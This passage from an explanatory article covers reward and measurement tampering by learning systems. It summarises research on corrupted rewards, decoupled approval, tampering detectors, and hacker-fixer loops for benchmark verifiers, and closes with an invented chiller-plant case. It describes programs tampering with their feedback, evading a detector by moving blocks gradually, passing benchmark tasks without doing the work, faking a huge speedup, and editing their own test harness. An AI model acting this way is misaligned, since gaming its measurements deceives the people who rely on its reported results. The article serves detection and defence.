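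The program can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from elsewhere. One observation point is enough if the designers know it to be safe. Otherwise the program needs more than 2q observation points, at most q of them corrupt, so that it can take a majority vote. For q = 1 this means three, as in two-out-of-three voting. If an optimizer can mislead three probes at once, q is 3, and the vote needs at least seven probes, with the other four out of the optimizer's reach. A single thermometer that the optimizer is known to be unable to influence is also enough, and costs much less than seven probes.

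When no cross-check is possible, Everitt and colleagues suggest picking at random from the high-scoring options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. They tested this in a small simulated grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, a standard learner averaged an apparent reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The best version of the random method had nearly the same apparent reward and a true reward of 0.77. With only one good square, its true reward was at most 0.38. The method therefore depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, and an engineer can't count the corrupt ones in advance.

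The theory also assumes that the distortion in each state is fixed, so it does not cover a program that changes the distortions, for instance by rewriting a calibration table.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action a program takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the program takes one action and a supervisor judges another, which the program draws separately from the same distribution. The program learns only from that judgment.

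For example, a program can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating the program receives. In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the program took, so working receives 1, tampering receives 10, and the program learns to tamper. If the program instead takes each action half the time and the supervisor rates a separately drawn action, tampering adds 10 in half the cases, or 5 on average, whichever action is being rated. Working then receives an average of 6 and tampering 5, so the program learns to work.

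The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the program collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks that the program could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
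| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| True rewards that the program could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

The program in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Most of the improvement came from approval itself, which judges each action by its long-term consequences and so gives the program no reason to seek chances to tamper later. Decoupling then removed about half to two-thirds of the remaining tampering. The figures are averages of only two runs per method.

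The proof assumes that tampering shifts the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own rating. They also assumed an accurate supervisor, and their experiment used a network trained on the true rewards. In a chiller plant, an engineer could judge a setting that the plant isn't using, but a thermometer can't measure its effect. The method is therefore better suited to human or software judgments than to physical readings.

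The detector missed no tampering when the researchers tested it on a program that had not trained against it. But a program trained with the penalty learned to evade the detector by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues note that developers can use a detector to decide whether to deploy a program, instead of using it in training.

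### Detecting tampering from 2023 to 2026

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presented four datasets for the task of finding cases where every measurement showed success but the desired result had not occurred. One dataset consisted of short programs that might remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements checked for a shiny object, a hard object and the word "Diamond", and some programs faked all three. The researchers assumed a trusted set of simple examples where the measurements were known to be right, then tried to adapt a language model to recognize false successes among harder examples.

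Four techniques beat simple baselines on the diamond task, although the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a model trained on the right answers. Some techniques also helped with stories about an AI system's business plans and with a task about edited text. None helped much on the most realistic task, judging whether a function that passed all its tests was correct.

One technique trains a detector on traces of failed tampering, which are cases where the measurements disagree, since something must have interfered with at least one of them. Plant engineers can similarly search the log for times when one sensor briefly departed from the others. A controller that later distorts the readings of all three probes may have distorted only one or two during its early trials.

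Other researchers compare a model's internal activity with its activity on trusted examples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in a question and to use a faulty rule when others did. Their detectors separated the two kinds of answer well on some tasks, particularly arithmetic, but none worked for all models and tasks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detection performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples were contaminated.

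*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reported better results in simulated environments. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combined detectors found 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. But some of the detectors compare the score with the true objective, and an engineer who could measure that would already have an independent check.

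*Alignment Tampering* (2026) used a test to detect when a model biases the human preferences it trains on. Given one prompt that triggered the bias and one that didn't, the test ranked them correctly 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found that monitors with fixed settings still flagged nearly all of a set of known hacks after the model had trained on a reward that used the monitors. But those hacks were stored texts, not the trained model's new responses, so the test would miss a model that had learned to hack in a new way, as the block-moving program did.

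This evidence comes from models and simulations, not physical sensors. In a plant, such detectors can at most indicate where to put a second instrument.

### Attacking and repairing a measurement automatically

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated attempts to break verifiers, the programs that score AI systems on benchmark tasks. In a survey of 1,968 tasks, AI models passed 323 (16%) without doing the work.

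The method alternates between three roles. An attacking model tries to get full marks without doing the task, and a repairing model patches the verifier to block any exploit the attacker finds. A solver then attempts the task without exploiting the verifier, and the system keeps the patch only if that solution passes. The cycle repeats for up to ten rounds or until the attacks fail. Tasks with similar verifiers share their patches.

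The attacker can read the verifier's code, which an ordinary test taker can't, and this helped a weaker model find exploits that stronger models had missed. On one KernelBench task, the attacker slowed down the original program and obtained an apparent speedup of 93,862x. An energy saving has the same weakness, because a wasteful baseline raises it as effectively as an efficient controller does.

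The team then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the patched verifiers.

| Share of attempts that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 0%, or 98% after a separate repair |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
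| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task, though all the tasks in that part of the benchmark use the same verifier. To save time, the team had replaced the honest model with a single stored solution. The patches blocked a common method of loading custom code, but nobody noticed because the stored solution did not use it, and the final verifier rejected every honest attempt. The separate repair fixed this without letting the attacks back in. On Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, a model did attempt the tasks honestly, but the patched verifiers still rejected more valid solutions than before.

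Better scoring rules can't recover information that the measurement never records. For example, one task asks for a file to be overwritten several times before deletion, but in the test environment the result looks the same as after an ordinary deletion. The evaluator needs another instrument to tell the two apart. For a physical plant, engineers would also want to run the attacks in a simulator first, but those runs would miss any weakness in the plant that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

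### After a surprising gain

Engineers should decide before a trial how large a gain would trigger an investigation, for instance twice the forecast. Otherwise a welcome result is likely to get less scrutiny than a disappointing one.

To investigate a suspect gain, the team first stops any learning, saves the software, settings and raw data, and postpones maintenance, because recalibrating a sensor could erase the evidence. This delays further improvement. If the suspected error could endanger people or equipment, the old controller should take over immediately. For agents that rewrite their own software, the team also needs a copy of the original test code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions of an agent inherit changes to the test code, so tampering can accumulate.

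The team then repeats the measurement with another instrument, preferably one that works on a different principle. The electricity bill is the cheapest check, but if the plant uses a fifth of the site's electricity, a 12% saving changes the bill by only 2.4%, which a mild month could hide. Portable meters on the plant's own supply cost more but show the saving more clearly.

If the instruments disagree, technicians can look for the cause by changing the surroundings, for example by moving a probe, altering a pump speed or disconnecting nearby equipment. Changing one thing at a time is slow but easy to interpret. Changing half of the remaining possible causes in each test is faster and finds a single cause among eight in three tests, but the result can mislead if two causes act together.

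Restoring the old controller shows whether the gain disappears. Alternating the two controllers is better than switching once, because slow changes in weather or equipment then affect both. However, the owner gives up any real saving on the days the old controller runs. The comparison must also hold constant the service actually delivered, such as the water temperature. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, each controller needs about 16(σ/d)² days, where σ is the standard deviation of daily results. If σ is 3%, detecting a difference of 3% takes 16 days per controller, and detecting a difference of 1% takes 144. Comparing the old controller with itself, as in an A/A test, gives a good estimate of σ.

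### An invented case: a plant that reports 12% savings

In this invented case, an office complex switches daily between its old controller and a learning controller for two months. At equal load and weather, logged power averages 800 kW under the old controller and 704 kW under the new one, a saving of 12%. The engineers had forecast 4%. Three probes mounted side by side in the supply pipe read 7.0 °C under both controllers.

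The team stops the new controller's training, copies its software and data, and postpones a recalibration of the probes. They then attach portable meters to the cables that supply the whole plant and install a reference thermometer further along the pipe. The controller receives no data from either. In the first week, the permanent meter again shows a saving of about 12%, so the gain is probably not luck, but the portable meters show only about 7%. The new controller makes much more use of a pump that the permanent meter does not cover. The reference thermometer also reads more than a degree higher on days when the new controller is running.

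Next, technicians return the pumps to their old speeds and leave the new controller's other settings alone. The gap between the reference thermometer and the three probes shrinks from 1.3 to 0.1 °C. At the new speeds, cold water from one chiller had been passing all three probes before it mixed with warmer water from another. A heat balance supports the reference thermometer's reading.

For the final comparison, the plant rotates daily among three arrangements, running each for 20 days. In the third, the team lowers the new controller's temperature limit until the reference thermometer reads the same as under the old controller.

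| | Old controller | New controller | New controller, lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three probes | 7.0 °C | 7.0 °C | 5.8 °C |
| Reference thermometer | 7.1 °C | 8.3 °C | 7.1 °C |
| Permanent meter | 800 kW | 704 kW | 733 kW |
| Portable meters | 820 kW | 764 kW | 793 kW |

Measured with the portable meters, the new controller saves 56 of 820 kW, or 6.8%. With equally cold water, the saving falls to 27 of 820 kW, or 3.3%. Of the reported 12%, 5.2 percentage points therefore came from the unmetered pump, 3.5 from warmer water and 3.3 from better control. With a daily standard deviation of 3%, the 95% interval for the real saving runs from about 1.4% to 5.2%, which includes the original forecast.

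The first two parts are measurement gaming by an algorithm, because complete metering and a correct temperature reading would have removed the advantage. The controller cost $150,000. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and continuous operation, the reported saving of 96 kW would repay that cost in about a year and a half, but the real saving of 27 kW will take more than five years. The owner keeps the controller, moves the probes to where the water is well mixed, adds a meter for the pump, and cancels plans to buy the same system for two other sites.
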